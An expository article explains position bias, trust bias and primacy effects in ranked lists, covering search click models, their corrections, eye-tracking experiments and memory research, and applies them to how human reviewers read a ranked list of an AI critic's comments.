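# Position bias and primacy effects in ranked lists, from search results to AI critiques

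## How order in a list affects attention and judgement

Position bias is the effect that an item's place in a list, regardless of its merit, has on how likely a person is to view, choose or accept it. Most of the research concerns web search, where companies can record large numbers of clicks on ranked results. Psychologists studied related effects of order on memory and persuasion long before search engines existed. Position bias could also affect how people read a newer kind of list, in which an AI model's comments on a piece of work are sorted for a human reader.

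Suppose a reviewer is judging a summary of a short story. An AI model has written eight comments, each naming a possible flaw, and the screen lists them in order of the model's own score, which appears beside each one. The reviewer reads the top comment, which points out that the summary leaves out the story's setting, accepts it, and doesn't respond to the other seven. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave a display much like this one to labellers, the people who write and rate text for OpenAI's training data.

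A model that writes such comments is called a critic. A critique is valid if it names a real flaw, so the "merit" of a critique is mostly its validity. The reviewer in the example may have clicked the top comment on merit alone, and if the critic sorts its comments well, that was the right choice. But the reviewer could have clicked it for other reasons, and each would call for a different remedy.

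### Five explanations besides merit

The simplest explanation for the top comment's advantage is that the reviewer never looked at the other seven. Search researchers call looking at an item "examination", to distinguish it from the item merely being on the page. Examination tends to fall with rank, and it can fall to zero. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) allows for a rank below which no user looks at anything, either because the page does not display the items or because the list is too long. An eye tracker can check directly whether the reviewer looked at each comment. An interface that keeps each comment folded until the reviewer opens it provides a cruder check. If lack of examination were the only cause, the top comment would have no advantage over other comments that the reviewer had demonstrably read.

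A reviewer may leave the lower comments in a list unread because of their position, or may have meant to read on but stopped because the first comment was good enough. The click record looks the same in both cases. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the quality of the upper comments and leaving the fifth where it is. If position alone determines what gets read, the fifth comment's chance of being read should stay the same, but if satisfaction does, weak comments at the top should lead the reviewer to read further. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) came close to this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* when they secretly reversed the order of Google's results. Participants scanned more results and clicked lower in the list. A very poor result could also have the opposite effect, making a person give up before reaching the next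 one. The task matters too. Someone looking for the name of a mountain needs one good page, whereas Saunders and colleagues asked labellers for as many critiques as they could think of, which gives a reader less reason to stop at the first.

Suppose that the eye tracker shows the reviewer reading the top two comments with equal care but accepting only the first, although the second was better. The reviewer may have treated rank itself as a recommendation. Trust bias is this extra readiness to choose an item, among those a person has examined, because it ranks high. Joachims and colleagues found that people looked at Google's first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more, and still strongly preferred the top result when the experimenters swapped the two. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) explains that a lack of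 examination prevents clicks that good items would have received, while trust bias adds clicks that poor items do not merit. In a list of critiques, those extra clicks would mean accepting flaws that do not exist. One way to test for trust bias is to tell reviewers that the order is random, which should weaken any preference based on trust in the ranking.

People may prefer high-ranked items without finding them more credible. In the three experiments of *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), participants were more likely to click accurate results at higher ranks. They rated the accurate results they clicked as more trustworthy than those they did not click, by 0.69 scale points, but the ratings did not vary with rank. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that people treat a high rank as a recommendation, but it does not refute the idea, because a person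 may find two pages equally trustworthy and still expect the higher one to answer the question better.

The first comment can also change how the reviewer reads the rest. After a comment about a missing setting, a second comment about a missing character may look like confirmation, while one about a wrong date may look like a quibble. This is one cause of primacy effects, in which items seen first influence memory or judgement more than later ones. Solomon Asch reported in 1946 that people thought better of a man when a description began with "intelligent" and "industrious" and ended with "envious" than when the order was reversed. Nobody had ranked the adjectives by merit, so trust in a ranking cannot explain the result. One interpretation is that the early words set a theme that changes how people understand the later ones. To test for this in critiques, an experimenter could keep the third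 comment fixed, vary the first, and see whether reviewers who had read the third in full judged it differently.

Asch's result could also be explained by attention decrement, meaning that people paid less attention to the later words. If the same happens with a list of comments, reviewers would spend less time on each successive comment and make more mistakes about it, whatever the content of the first. A reviewer who started at the bottom would be less careful with the comments at the top, whereas trust bias would favour the top comment wherever the reviewer started. Asking for a response to every comment should also reduce the decrement, if it keeps people attentive.

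More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. A reviewer might trust the top comment, read it closely, skim the next two and stop. Vardasbi and colleagues use "position bias" only for the effect of unequal examination and treat trust bias as separate. A wider definition that includes both suits critiques better, because accepting an invalid critique does the same damage whatever led the reviewer to accept it.

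### Memory for lists and the serial-position curve

The best-known primacy effect comes from memory research and only partly applies to lists on a screen. In a free-recall test, people study a list of words and then recall as many as they can in any order. They remember words at the beginning and end better than those in the middle, so a graph of the chance of recall against position in the list is U-shaped. Psychologists call this graph the serial-position curve. They call the advantage of the early words primacy and that of the last words recency.

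In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, Rundus and Atkinson (1969) showed eight Stanford students lists of 20 nouns, one word at a time for five seconds each. They asked the students to repeat aloud any words from the list as they studied, and taped which words they rehearsed in each five-second interval. The first time students saw a list, they rehearsed the first word in an average of 6.5 intervals and the last word in only one. Recall rose with the number of rehearsals, which fits the idea that early words benefit from extra rehearsal while few other words compete for attention. The final words were rehearsed little but were still fresh in memory, and students recalled words they had rehearsed in the last interval with probability 0.92. Rundus and Atkinson regarded their evidence as correlational because the students chose which words to repeat.

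When experimenters put an unrelated mathematics task between the list and the test, recency disappeared and primacy stayed almost unchanged. One explanation is that the task clears a short-term store that holds the last few words. But *Specialized recall procedures* (2026), a review by Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana, notes that recency also appears over long time scales, when people do a distracting task after every word, and that this argues against the classic two-store account. The shape of the curve also depends on which word people recall first. They typically start with one of the last words in an immediate test and with one of the first after a delay filled with another task. With very short lists, they tend to start with the first word even in an immediate test.

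The recall task tests memory for items that are no longer in view. A reviewer with eight comments on the screen can reread any of them and doesn't need to rehearse them. If memory governed the choice, the eighth comment should benefit as well as the first, at least when the reviewer decides right after reading. Memory probably matters more when the comments are long, or when the reviewer closes the list before writing a verdict. This is an inference from the recall task, not a finding about critiques.

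### Order in persuasion

Research on persuasion comes closer to the reviewer's position, because it measures what people come to believe. In 1925 Frederick Lund gave college students a text supporting one side of a controversial issue, then a text supporting the other. Whichever text they read first had more influence. Psychologists generally accepted this as a law of primacy until 1950, when Cromwell reported that later arguments were more effective. Experiments since then have found both patterns.

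Hogarth and Einhorn proposed in 1992 that whether primacy or recency occurs depends on when people form their judgement. If people wait until they have all the information, they anchor on the first piece and adjust too little for later ones, which produces primacy. If they update after each piece, the latest one weighs most, which produces recency. Support for this prediction is mixed. Smith, Greenlees and Manley (2009) asked people to assess an ultimate frisbee player from videos in which the player's skill either rose or fell. The early impression dominated in three of the four groups. The remaining group, which made all its assessments after each skill, showed no order effect, so judging step by step removed primacy without producing the recency that the model predicts. Petty, Tormala and colleagues (2001) found that people who enjoy effortful thinking showed primacy when the arguments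 came in grouped blocks and recency when the arguments were not grouped.

This suggests that the interface for reading critiques could affect the direction of the bias, though nobody has shown that it does. Accepting or rejecting each comment in turn resembles step-by-step judgement, while reading all eight and then giving the summary a single grade resembles judgement at the end, where primacy is more likely. Saunders and colleagues' display involved both, since labellers could accept individual comments and also rated the whole answer from 1 to 7.

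### Why clicks by rank do not measure bias

People choose lower-ranked items less often partly because of position bias and partly because a good ranking puts better items on top, so counting choices at each rank doesn't isolate position bias. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) states that a raw click-through rate (the share of displays that lead to a click) is not very meaningful, since it reflects both relevance and position.

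Differences in acceptance rates by position can reflect the order in which the critic puts its comments as well as the reviewer's bias. Suppose a critic writes lists of eight comments, and the first is valid in 80 per cent of lists and the last in 20 per cent. A reviewer who reads all eight, ignores their order and accepts exactly the valid ones will still accept 80 per cent of first comments and 20 per cent of last ones. If a critic instead tends to put its best comments last, a reviewer heavily biased towards early comments could accept comments at the same rate in every position.

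Researchers can separate the effect of position from the effect of quality by moving items around. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims describe a search engine for academic articles whose users clicked the fifth result for only about 5 per cent of queries. When the researchers moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, users clicked it more often than that. The fiftieth result is unlikely to have usually been better than the fifth, which suggests that its new position drew the extra clicks.

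Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) observe in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* that a missing click may mean that the person did not look at the result or that it was not relevant, and the log does not show which. A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of position by randomly either leaving the top result in place or swapping it with the result at some lower rank. The results that stay and the results that move are equally relevant on average, so any difference in their click rates must come from position. These swaps give some users a worse ranking, so Agarwal and colleagues instead use existing logs from several ranking systems that placed the same result at different ranks. This works only if each system received the same mix of queries.

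Both an item's position and its relevance affect whether people click on it. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) found that higher ranks drew more clicks even when the recommendations were shuffled. But the click-through rate at a given rank also rose by an average of 29 per cent when that rank held the most relevant item.

When nobody can reorder the list, a statistical correction may work instead. The usual one gives more weight to clicks at ranks where people seldom look. It relies on a model of how people read, so its results are wrong if that model is. Vardasbi and colleagues prove, for example, that this kind of reweighting cannot in general remove trust bias. Even a clean swap measures only the total effect of position. Finding out how much each of the five explanations contributes requires further evidence, such as eye movements or reading times.

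The same limits apply to the opening case, where Saunders and colleagues sorted the critiques by score, so any advantage the top critique has reflects both its position and its likely merit. Applying findings about search results to critiques therefore means inferring from one kind of list to another.

### Ranking quality and calibration

How much of the top comment's success comes from merit depends on the critic's ranking quality and calibration, which are easy to confuse. Ranking quality is how reliably the critic places valid comments above invalid ones, whatever scores it gives them. Calibration is how closely the critic's stated confidence matches the share of comments at that confidence that are valid. For example, if a critic is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the comments it scores at 0.8 are valid.

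A critic's scores can rank comments well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score from a well-calibrated critic would keep the order the same but ruin the calibration. A critic that gives every comment a score of 0.5, when half of them are valid, is perfectly calibrated but no use for sorting. The helpfulness score that Saunders and colleagues displayed is the probability that the model gives to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether a critique is valid and helpful. It can be used to rank critiques, and a reviewer may also read it as the actual chance that a critique is valid and helpful.

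The score matters most when the work has no flaws. In the critique task, Saunders and colleagues made the model critique even perfect answers. All eight critiques of a perfect summary would be invalid, but one would still be listed first. The reviewer could tell it was invalid only from a low score, and only if the critic's scores were well calibrated.

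## Mathematical models of choice from a ranked list

Researchers need a model of how people read a list to separate the effect of an item's merit on its clicks from the effect of its position. Most such models combine the probability that a person looks at an item with the probability that they choose it once they have looked. The models differ in which factors affect each probability, so the choice of model can change which of two items is rated higher by a search engine.

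### The position-based model

The position-based model assumes that people click an item exactly when they examine it and find it relevant. Examination depends only on the rank, and relevance depends only on the item. The chance of a click is the product of the two:

P(click at rank k) = θₖ × γ

Here θₖ (theta) is the chance that a person examines rank k, and γ (gamma) is the item's relevance, the chance that a person who examines the item finds it relevant. Relevance is a probability because people who type the same query want different things.

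Suppose everyone looks at the first rank and 60 per cent of people look at the second, so θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.6. Item A, with relevance 0.5, is first, and item B, with relevance 0.7, is second. People click A in 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 of displays and B in 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A search engine that ranked by clicks would keep A first even though B is more relevant, and later clicks would appear to confirm that order.

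Dividing each click rate by θ fixes this. A stays at 0.50, and B rises to 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.70. Researchers call this inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is θ, the chance of examination. In practice they weight each click by 1/θ, so a click at the second rank counts as 1.67 clicks. Vardasbi and colleagues note that researchers must know the values of θ and that none can be zero. Very small values are also a problem, because if only 2 per cent of people look at a rank, one accidental click there counts as 50.

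The formula also assumes that items do not affect one another. Chapelle and Zhang (2009) point out in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* that the formula therefore cannot account for people who skip a relevant result only because the one above it satisfied them.

### The cascade model

In the cascade model, a person starts at the top and decides about each item before moving to the next. Someone who clicks leaves the list for good, and someone who skips an item always goes on to the next one. To click the third item, a person must therefore skip the first, which happens with chance 1 − γ₁, then skip the second, with chance 1 − γ₂, and then find the third relevant. For any rank i, the chance is

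P(click at rank i) = γᵢ × (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × … × (1 − γᵢ₋₁)

With the same pair of items, half of all people click A. The other half go on to B, and 70 per cent of them click it, so B's click rate is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The remaining 15 per cent click nothing. If B came first, its click rate would be 0.70 and A's would be 0.15. In either order 85 per cent of people click something, so the order affects which item they choose but not whether they choose one.

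The model has no parameter for position. B loses clicks only because A is good enough that half the readers stop there. If a poor item with a relevance of 0.1 took A's place, B's click rate would rise to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, whereas under the position-based model it would stay at 0.42. Chapelle and Zhang use this difference to explain why clicks fall off faster with rank when people are looking for a particular website than when they want information on a subject. Other researchers had accounted for the faster drop by giving each type of search its own θ values. Chapelle and Zhang argue that it happens because the top result for a particular website is usually excellent, so few people need to read further, and not because of the type of search itself.

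The two models also require different corrections. If people read in a cascade, B's click rate should include only the displays in which they reached B. Of 1,000 people, 500 click A, and 350 of the other 500 click B, which gives the correct 0.70. Dividing B's overall click rate by a fixed θ₂ of 0.6 gives only 0.58. The error grows with the relevance of the item above. If A had a relevance of 0.65, people would click B in 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 of displays, the division would give 0.41, and A would wrongly appear better than B. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) demonstrated the problem with simulated clicks. A ranking system trained with the position-based correction performed significantly better when the simulated people followed the position-based model than when they followed a cascade-type model, with the same queries and number of clicks.

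### A test on a live search engine

*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell, Zoeter, Taylor and Ramsey, 2008) tested four hypotheses about position bias by perturbing the rankings of a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. The baseline hypothesis was that people look at every result and judge each on its merits, so position has no effect. The second was that some people click the first result indiscriminately. The third was the position-based model, in which attention declines with rank, and the fourth was the cascade model. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which gives each result and each rank a score, adds the two and converts the sum into a click probability.

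The cascade model explained the data best at early ranks. Neither indiscriminate clicking on the first result nor a simple decline in attention explained the data well. The cascade model did less well further down the list, where the baseline seemed most accurate, according to *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007), a summary written at the time. Craswell and Taylor suggested that people may click the first result near the top that looks relevant, but scan all the results before clicking any if nothing near the top does.

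Guo, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, attribute the failure at lower ranks mostly to a different cause, the assumption that a person clicks only once. In their data, which covered millions of searches with at least one click, people clicked an average of 1.14 results per search, so most searches fit the assumption. But people who read down the list make any second click below the first, so the exceptions would affect the lower ranks most.

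Guo and colleagues therefore added a chance, λ (lambda), that a person returns to the list after clicking. The probability that a person examines B is then (1 − γ) + λγ, where γ is A's relevance. If λ is 0, this is the cascade model, and if λ is 1, everyone examines every result. With λ at 0.4, 70 per cent of people examine B and 49 per cent click it, almost as many as click A. On searches held back for testing, this dependent click model gave the observed clicks a probability about 8 per cent higher per search than a model without position bias, in which everyone examines every result. The model without position bias was nearly as good at predicting which result people clicked first, but much worse at predicting the last. Its good performance is weak evidence against position bias, because Guo and colleagues did not alter the rankings. Many results therefore probably stayed near one rank,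 and a result's estimated relevance could include the effect of its position.

For a reviewer who has to find as many flaws as possible, λ is probably high, and the pure cascade model cannot describe anyone who accepts two comments from the same list. Both points are inferences from how the models work, since none of these studies involved critiques.

Chapelle and Zhang changed the cascade model in another way, by separating what attracts a click from what satisfies the person who clicks. In their dynamic Bayesian network, people click a result that looks relevant in the list and stop if the page satisfies them. If it does not, or if they skip the result, they either examine the next result or give up. Chapelle and Zhang tested the model on 58 million search sessions from the United Kingdom. They took pages that had appeared both at the top and lower down, hid the sessions in which each page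 came first, and predicted its click rate in first place from the remaining sessions. Their model was more accurate than the position-based and cascade models. It worked best when they set the chance of continuing to 0.9, which suggests that people tend to keep looking when they have not found what they want.

Chapelle and Zhang discarded the roughly 3 per cent of sessions in which people clicked results out of order, because a model in which people only read downward gives those sessions zero probability. Their distinction between attraction and satisfaction would also be useful for critiques. A comment can sound convincing but prove wrong when the reviewer checks it against the work, and a reviewer who never checks will stop after a comment that only sounds right.

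### Adding trust bias

The position-based and cascade models both assume that people who look at an item judge it equally well at every rank. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, dropped this assumption. They extended the position-based model with two chances for each rank: aₖ, the chance that a person who examines a relevant item chooses it, and bₖ, the chance that a person who examines an irrelevant item chooses it anyway. The formula becomes

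P(click at rank k) = θₖ × [aₖγ + bₖ(1 − γ)]

If a is 1 and b is 0 at every rank, the model reduces to the ordinary position-based model. Trust bias appears as a change in a or b between ranks.

Suppose that people who examine the first rank choose every relevant item and 30 per cent of irrelevant ones (a = 1, b = 0.3), while those who examine the second choose 90 per cent of relevant items and 10 per cent of irrelevant ones (a = 0.9, b = 0.1). A's click rate is now 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and B's is 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.396. Dividing by θ gives 0.65 for A and 0.66 for B, so B appears only slightly more relevant, although its probability of relevance is 0.7 and A's is 0.5. If b at the first rank were 0.35, A would appear more relevant than B.

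Dividing by a different number does not help. With these values, people click an entirely irrelevant item 30 per cent of the time at the first rank and 6 per cent at the second, a ratio of 5. For an entirely relevant item, the rates are 100 per cent and 54 per cent, a ratio of 1.85. A weight that makes irrelevant items comparable across the two ranks will therefore distort the comparison between relevant ones. Vardasbi and colleagues use the same point to prove that reweighting cannot in general remove trust bias. A single pair of weights can treat equally relevant items equally only if a and b change by the same proportion between ranks, which they consider so unlikely that it can be ignored in practice.

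Agarwal and colleagues had proposed multiplying each reweighted click by a / (a + b), which estimates the chance that a chosen item is relevant. This estimate assumes that half of all items are relevant. In the example, the method gives the correct value for A, whose relevance is 0.5, but underestimates B's relevance. It can also put items in the wrong order. If A's relevance were 0.1 and B's were 0.2, the estimates would be 0.28 and 0.23.

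Vardasbi and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting before dividing. They rewrote the formula as

P(click at rank k) = αₖγ + βₖ, where αₖ = θₖ(aₖ − bₖ) and βₖ = θₖbₖ

Here β is the rate at which people click an entirely irrelevant item at that rank, and α is how much higher the rate is for an entirely relevant item. An affine transformation multiplies by one number and adds another. The affine correction reverses this by subtracting β from the click rate and dividing the result by α. This gives (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.50 for A and (0.396 − 0.06) / 0.48 = 0.70 for B.

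| Relevance estimate | Item A, first | Item B, second |
|---|---|---|
| True relevance | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Raw click rate | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Click rate divided by θ | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Correction by Agarwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Affine correction | 0.50 | 0.70 |

When applied to a single display, the affine correction counts a missing click as evidence against the item. In the example, each display at the first rank adds 1 to an item's total if the person clicks and subtracts 0.43 if not. At the second rank, a click adds 1.96 and a missing click subtracts 0.125. A missing click subtracts more at the first rank because an irrelevant item is more likely to be clicked there. The correction fails when α is zero, which happens when nobody looks at that rank or when people choose relevant and irrelevant items there equally often. In both cases, clicks contain no information about relevance.

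### How strong trust bias appears to be

Agarwal and colleagues estimated a and b from two weeks of searches in Gmail and Google Drive in May 2018, with five or six results per query. Across the first five ranks, which they plotted, a was nearly constant because people who examined a relevant result rarely passed it over. But b was much higher at the top than lower down, especially in Google Drive, so most of the errors were clicks on irrelevant results near the top. If the same held for critiques, the main danger would be that reviewers accept invalid comments at the top of the list. Reviewers who read as far as a valid comment near the bottom would usually recognise it.

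The sizes of *a* and *b* are less certain than their pattern across ranks. Agarwal and colleagues scaled their estimates to make *a* equal 1 at the first rank, so their plot does not show the absolute rate at which people clicked an irrelevant top result. Vardasbi and colleagues approximated the pattern by lowering *a* from 0.98 at the first rank to 0.94 at the fifth. They set *b* at rank *k* to its first-rank value divided by *k*, and tried 0.35 and 0.65 as the first-rank value.

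Allowing for trust improved the fit to held-out clicks on all three of Agarwal and colleagues' data sets, by 3 to 5 per cent in log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well a model predicts the data. It also raised the estimates of how often people examined lower results, because the older position-based model had counted some distrust of low ranks as failure to look at them. One weakness is that the list disappeared as soon as a person clicked, so a click on an upper result ruled out a click on a lower one, as in a cascade. Neither model represents this.

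A live test in Gmail, with about 100 million queries for each version of the ranking system, was less conclusive. The version trained with the trust correction raised the share of searches with a click by 0.33 per cent (±0.28) over a version whose position correction came from randomly swapped results. A third version, which used the position-based model without trust, raised it by 0.26 per cent (±0.40) over the same baseline. The difference between these gains is far smaller than the margins of error, so the test does not show that modelling trust was better than modelling position alone.

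The evidence for the affine correction comes from simulations. Vardasbi and colleagues generated up to eight million artificial clicks on two public collections of search results that experts had labelled for relevance. Their correction brought the trained system closer to the optimal ranking than earlier methods did. Because the artificial users followed the trust model exactly, the simulations test whether the correction works when the model is true, but not how well the model describes real people.

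Trust bias in search is hard to measure because nobody knows for certain which results each person would find relevant. Randomising the order is not enough, according to Agarwal and colleagues, because it yields one average click rate for each rank, which mixes θ, a and b. Critiques could be easier to study. If experts have established which comments are valid, a researcher can count how often reviewers accept valid and invalid comments at each rank. Those two rates are θa and θb, and Vardasbi and colleagues show that the affine correction needs only these.

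### Uncertainty about bias and relevance

Even the position-based model can leave its two quantities undetermined. Suppose A is ranked first and B second, with click rates of 0.50 and 0.42. These rates fit a θ₂ of 0.6 and a relevance of 0.7 for B. They fit equally well if θ₂ is 0.84 and B is exactly as relevant as A, or if θ₂ is 0.42 and everyone who sees B wants it. Showing the same list to more people would give a more precise estimate of the product θ₂ × γ, but not of either factor. Moving B to the first rank would separate them. If B's click rate there is 0.70, θ₂ must be 0.6.

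Most methods still report a single best estimate of each quantity. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) replaces each estimate with a probability distribution. The distribution represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from the randomness of individual clicks. For example, if θ₂, the probability that a person looks at the second rank, is estimated at 0.6, a distribution over θ₂ shows how uncertain that estimate is.

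Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis use beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1 and have two parameters. The ratio of the parameters sets the average, and their sum determines how narrow the distribution is. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4 has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. With parameters 60 and 40, the average is the same but the standard deviation is about 0.05. Because there are few ranks, the method learns the two parameters for each rank directly. For each item, a neural network predicts the parameters from the item's features, so it can express uncertainty about items that nobody has seen. In experiments, they found that their method captured uncertainty on new data, while standard policy gradients, a common training technique, failed to learn meaningful distributions.

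The width of these distributions is only a rough guide. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis acknowledge that, in theory, their training objective favours distributions that shrink to a single point, but they defend the approach as a useful heuristic. They also treat bias and relevance as independent, so the model cannot represent that a lower θ₂ would imply a higher relevance for B. Finally, the distributions describe uncertainty only within the position-based model, so if people read in a cascade or trust high ranks, a distribution could be narrow around the wrong value.

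### When favouring the top is rational

Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, argues that the effect of rank can be a sensible response to information, whereas all the corrections above treat it as a distortion to remove. A search engine tries to put relevant items first, and people know this, so an item's rank is evidence of its merit.

In Ma's model, the search engine sorts items by a noisy score of their relevance. The user sees the order but not the scores. Looking at an item takes a fixed amount of effort and reveals its true relevance. The user can stop at any time and take either the best item found so far or an outside option. Each look can also change the user's opinion of the whole page, since a poor item near the top suggests that the rest may be poor too.

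Ma proves that no reading order is better for a user in this situation than top to bottom. The best policy is to stop once the best item found exceeds the user's current estimate of the page's quality by a large enough margin, which varies with depth. A simpler calculation, which ignores what the user learns about the page, shows why people are less likely to look at lower items. Suppose a person has found an item worth 0.7, the next one is worth either 1 or nothing, and looking takes effort worth 0.05. A good item would add 0.3, so looking is worthwhile only if the chance of a good item is above one in six. If that chance is 40 per cent at the second rank and 10 per cent at the sixth, a rational person will look at the second item but not the sixth.

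The model distinguishes three reasons for looking at only one item. The user may trust the ranking so much that they would have stopped whatever the first item was. They may have been willing to continue but found the first item good enough to keep. Or the first item may have been so bad that they gave up on the page. These cases look the same in a record of how far people read, though a later event such as a purchase can help tell them apart. Ma also predicts that people are most likely to continue after a mediocre item, because a very good one satisfies them and a very bad one puts them off. In ordinary cascade models, by contrast, a better item can only make people more likely to stop.

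Ma applied the model to public search logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. A ranking system trained on how far people read agreed with expert judgements of relevance more closely than comparable systems trained on clicks. This suggests that reading depth is a useful sign of relevance. The result is only indirect evidence that people weigh benefits and drawbacks as the model describes, because the experts judged web pages, not users' decisions to stop.

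Ma's model explains why people look at low-ranked items less often, but it does not explain trust bias, because it assumes that looking at an item reveals exactly how relevant it is. Ma leaves partial information, such as the short extract under a search result, to future work. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, suggests how the argument could extend to trust. The critic's first comment is valid in 80 per cent of lists and its last in 20 per cent. If a reviewer reads both comments and is unsure about each, but the text of each is twice as likely if the comment is valid as if it is invalid, then the first is about 89 per cent likely to be valid and the last about 33 per cent. Accepting only the first would be reasonable, even though the text provided equally strong evidence for both.

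This justification depends on the reviewer correctly judging how reliable the critic is. If only half of the critic's first comments are valid, the same evidence makes the first comment 67 per cent likely to be valid, and a reviewer who assumes 89 per cent will be overconfident. The experiment in which Joachims and colleagues secretly reordered Google's results therefore does not settle whether people were irrational. The participants had no reason to doubt that the order was Google's, and favouring the top result may have been a sensible policy that failed because of the deception.

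Other assumptions in Ma's model fit search better than critiques. The user in the model keeps only the best item, so a good find makes further reading less worthwhile. A reviewer looking for every flaw should keep reading as long as the chance that the next comment is valid justifies the effort. The model also assumes that ranking errors for different items are independent, but a critic that has misunderstood a story may write several invalid comments for that reason and rank them all highly.

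Ma points out that a more informative ranking leads people to look at fewer low-ranked items, so the system collects less of the evidence needed to find mistakes in the ranking. This problem arises even when people's preference for the top is fully rational. Critiques would add a further problem. If reviewers accept a comment partly because the critic ranked it first, their acceptance partly repeats the critic's judgement, and counting it as independent confirmation would overstate the critic's reliability.

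## Eye-tracking and laboratory experiments with reordered search results

An eye tracker directly measures how often people look at each rank, which models of position bias have to estimate from clicks. In a laboratory, researchers can also reorder the results without telling the participants, which shows how many of the top result's clicks come from its position.

### What an eye tracker records

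A typical eye tracker shines a light at the eyes and films the reflections, which software uses to work out where on the screen a person is looking. The eyes rest on one spot, then jump to another. Granka, Joachims and Gay (2004), in *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search*, define a fixation as a steady gaze of about 200 to 300 milliseconds, during which a person can take in information. Joachims and colleagues put the jumps between fixations at 40 to 50 milliseconds, too short for people to absorb much. Researchers therefore draw a box around each search result and count the result as examined if at least one fixation falls inside the box.

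A fixation shows the eye stopped on a result, but not that the person understood or believed it. Studies also differ in the shortest gaze they count, from 50 milliseconds to a full second, so their percentages are not exactly comparable. The equipment misses some looks, too. In the first phase of their study, Joachims and colleagues recorded a look at the clicked result before 90.6 per cent of clicks on the first result and 81.8 per cent of clicks on the sixth. People presumably saw what they clicked, so the missing looks probably come from measurement error or from reading out of the corner of the eye.

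Some researchers track the mouse pointer as a cheaper substitute for eye-tracking. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements* (2025) describes mouse movement as a fairly reasonable proxy for gaze on search pages. It provides recordings of both, so researchers can check predictions made from mouse movement against real fixations.

### Equal viewing, unequal clicks

Granka and colleagues asked undergraduates to answer ten questions using Google and obtained complete eye-tracking data from 26 of 36 recruits, covering 397 queries. Participants took an average of 7.78 seconds to choose a result. Before their first click, they looked at the first two results for almost the same time but clicked the first far more often.

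Viewing time fell sharply after the second result but was roughly level from the sixth to the tenth. Granka and colleagues attribute this to the need to scroll, since only the first five or six results fit on the screen. People who scrolled looked at the remaining results fairly evenly.

The near-equal viewing times suggest that a lack of examination does not explain the whole gap in clicks, which points to trust bias. But Google's first result may also have usually been better. Because nobody had changed the order, the data could not separate the effect of trust from the effect of quality.

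Viewing also varied between searches in a way the averages don't show. Joachims and colleagues found that when people clicked the first result, they had looked at the second beforehand only 56.8 per cent of the time. Much of the second result's viewing time must therefore have come from searches in which people clicked something else or nothing. In about four in ten clicks on the first result, the person may never have considered the second, so trust is not needed to explain those clicks.

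These two sets of findings probably come from the same students. The participants have the same average age, the same numbers of men and women, and the same number who mainly used Google. The findings should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

### The Cornell experiment

The researchers then changed the order of the results. Two 2007 articles describe this Cornell University experiment in more detail than the 2005 conference paper: *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* by Joachims, Granka and colleagues, and *In Google we trust* by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues.

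In the first phase, 34 students used Google as normal. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 22 new students to see results in Google's usual order, with the top two swapped, or with the whole page of about ten reversed. They got usable eye-tracking data from 16 of these students, six in the usual-order group and five in each of the others.

The students all worked on the same ten tasks. Five involved finding a particular page, such as the homepage of a statistician named Michael Jordan, and five involved finding a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. Students typed their own queries. A server between them and Google changed the order of the results and removed the advertisements. When the researchers asked afterwards, no student had suspected any manipulation.

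To measure merit separately from position, the researchers recruited judges who had not taken part. The judges saw the results in random order and ranked them by how promising the title and short extract looked. When two judges both had a preference between two results from the second phase, they agreed 82.5 per cent of the time.

Joachims and colleagues report click counts for the top two positions on 85 pages in normal order and 114 swapped pages. These counts give the following rates.

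| Result | Share of pages with a click when shown first | Share of pages with a click when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Google's top result | 42% | 12% |
| Google's second result | 34% | 8% |

Moving Google's second result up one place made people about four times as likely to click it. Google's original ranking of the two results made much less difference. In first place, its top result was clicked 42 per cent of the time and its second result 34 per cent, while in second place the figures were 12 and 8 per cent. This is partly because the two results were often close in merit. In the normal condition, the judges preferred the first result on 36 pages and the second on 20, and rated them equal on 29.

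Across the normal and swapped conditions, people clicked exactly one of the top two results on 36 pages where the judges had ranked the first as better, and 34 of those clicks went to the first. They also clicked exactly one on 24 pages where the judges had ranked the second as better, but only nine of those clicks went to the second. If people had judged both results on merit alone, the better one should have received about the same share of clicks in either position.

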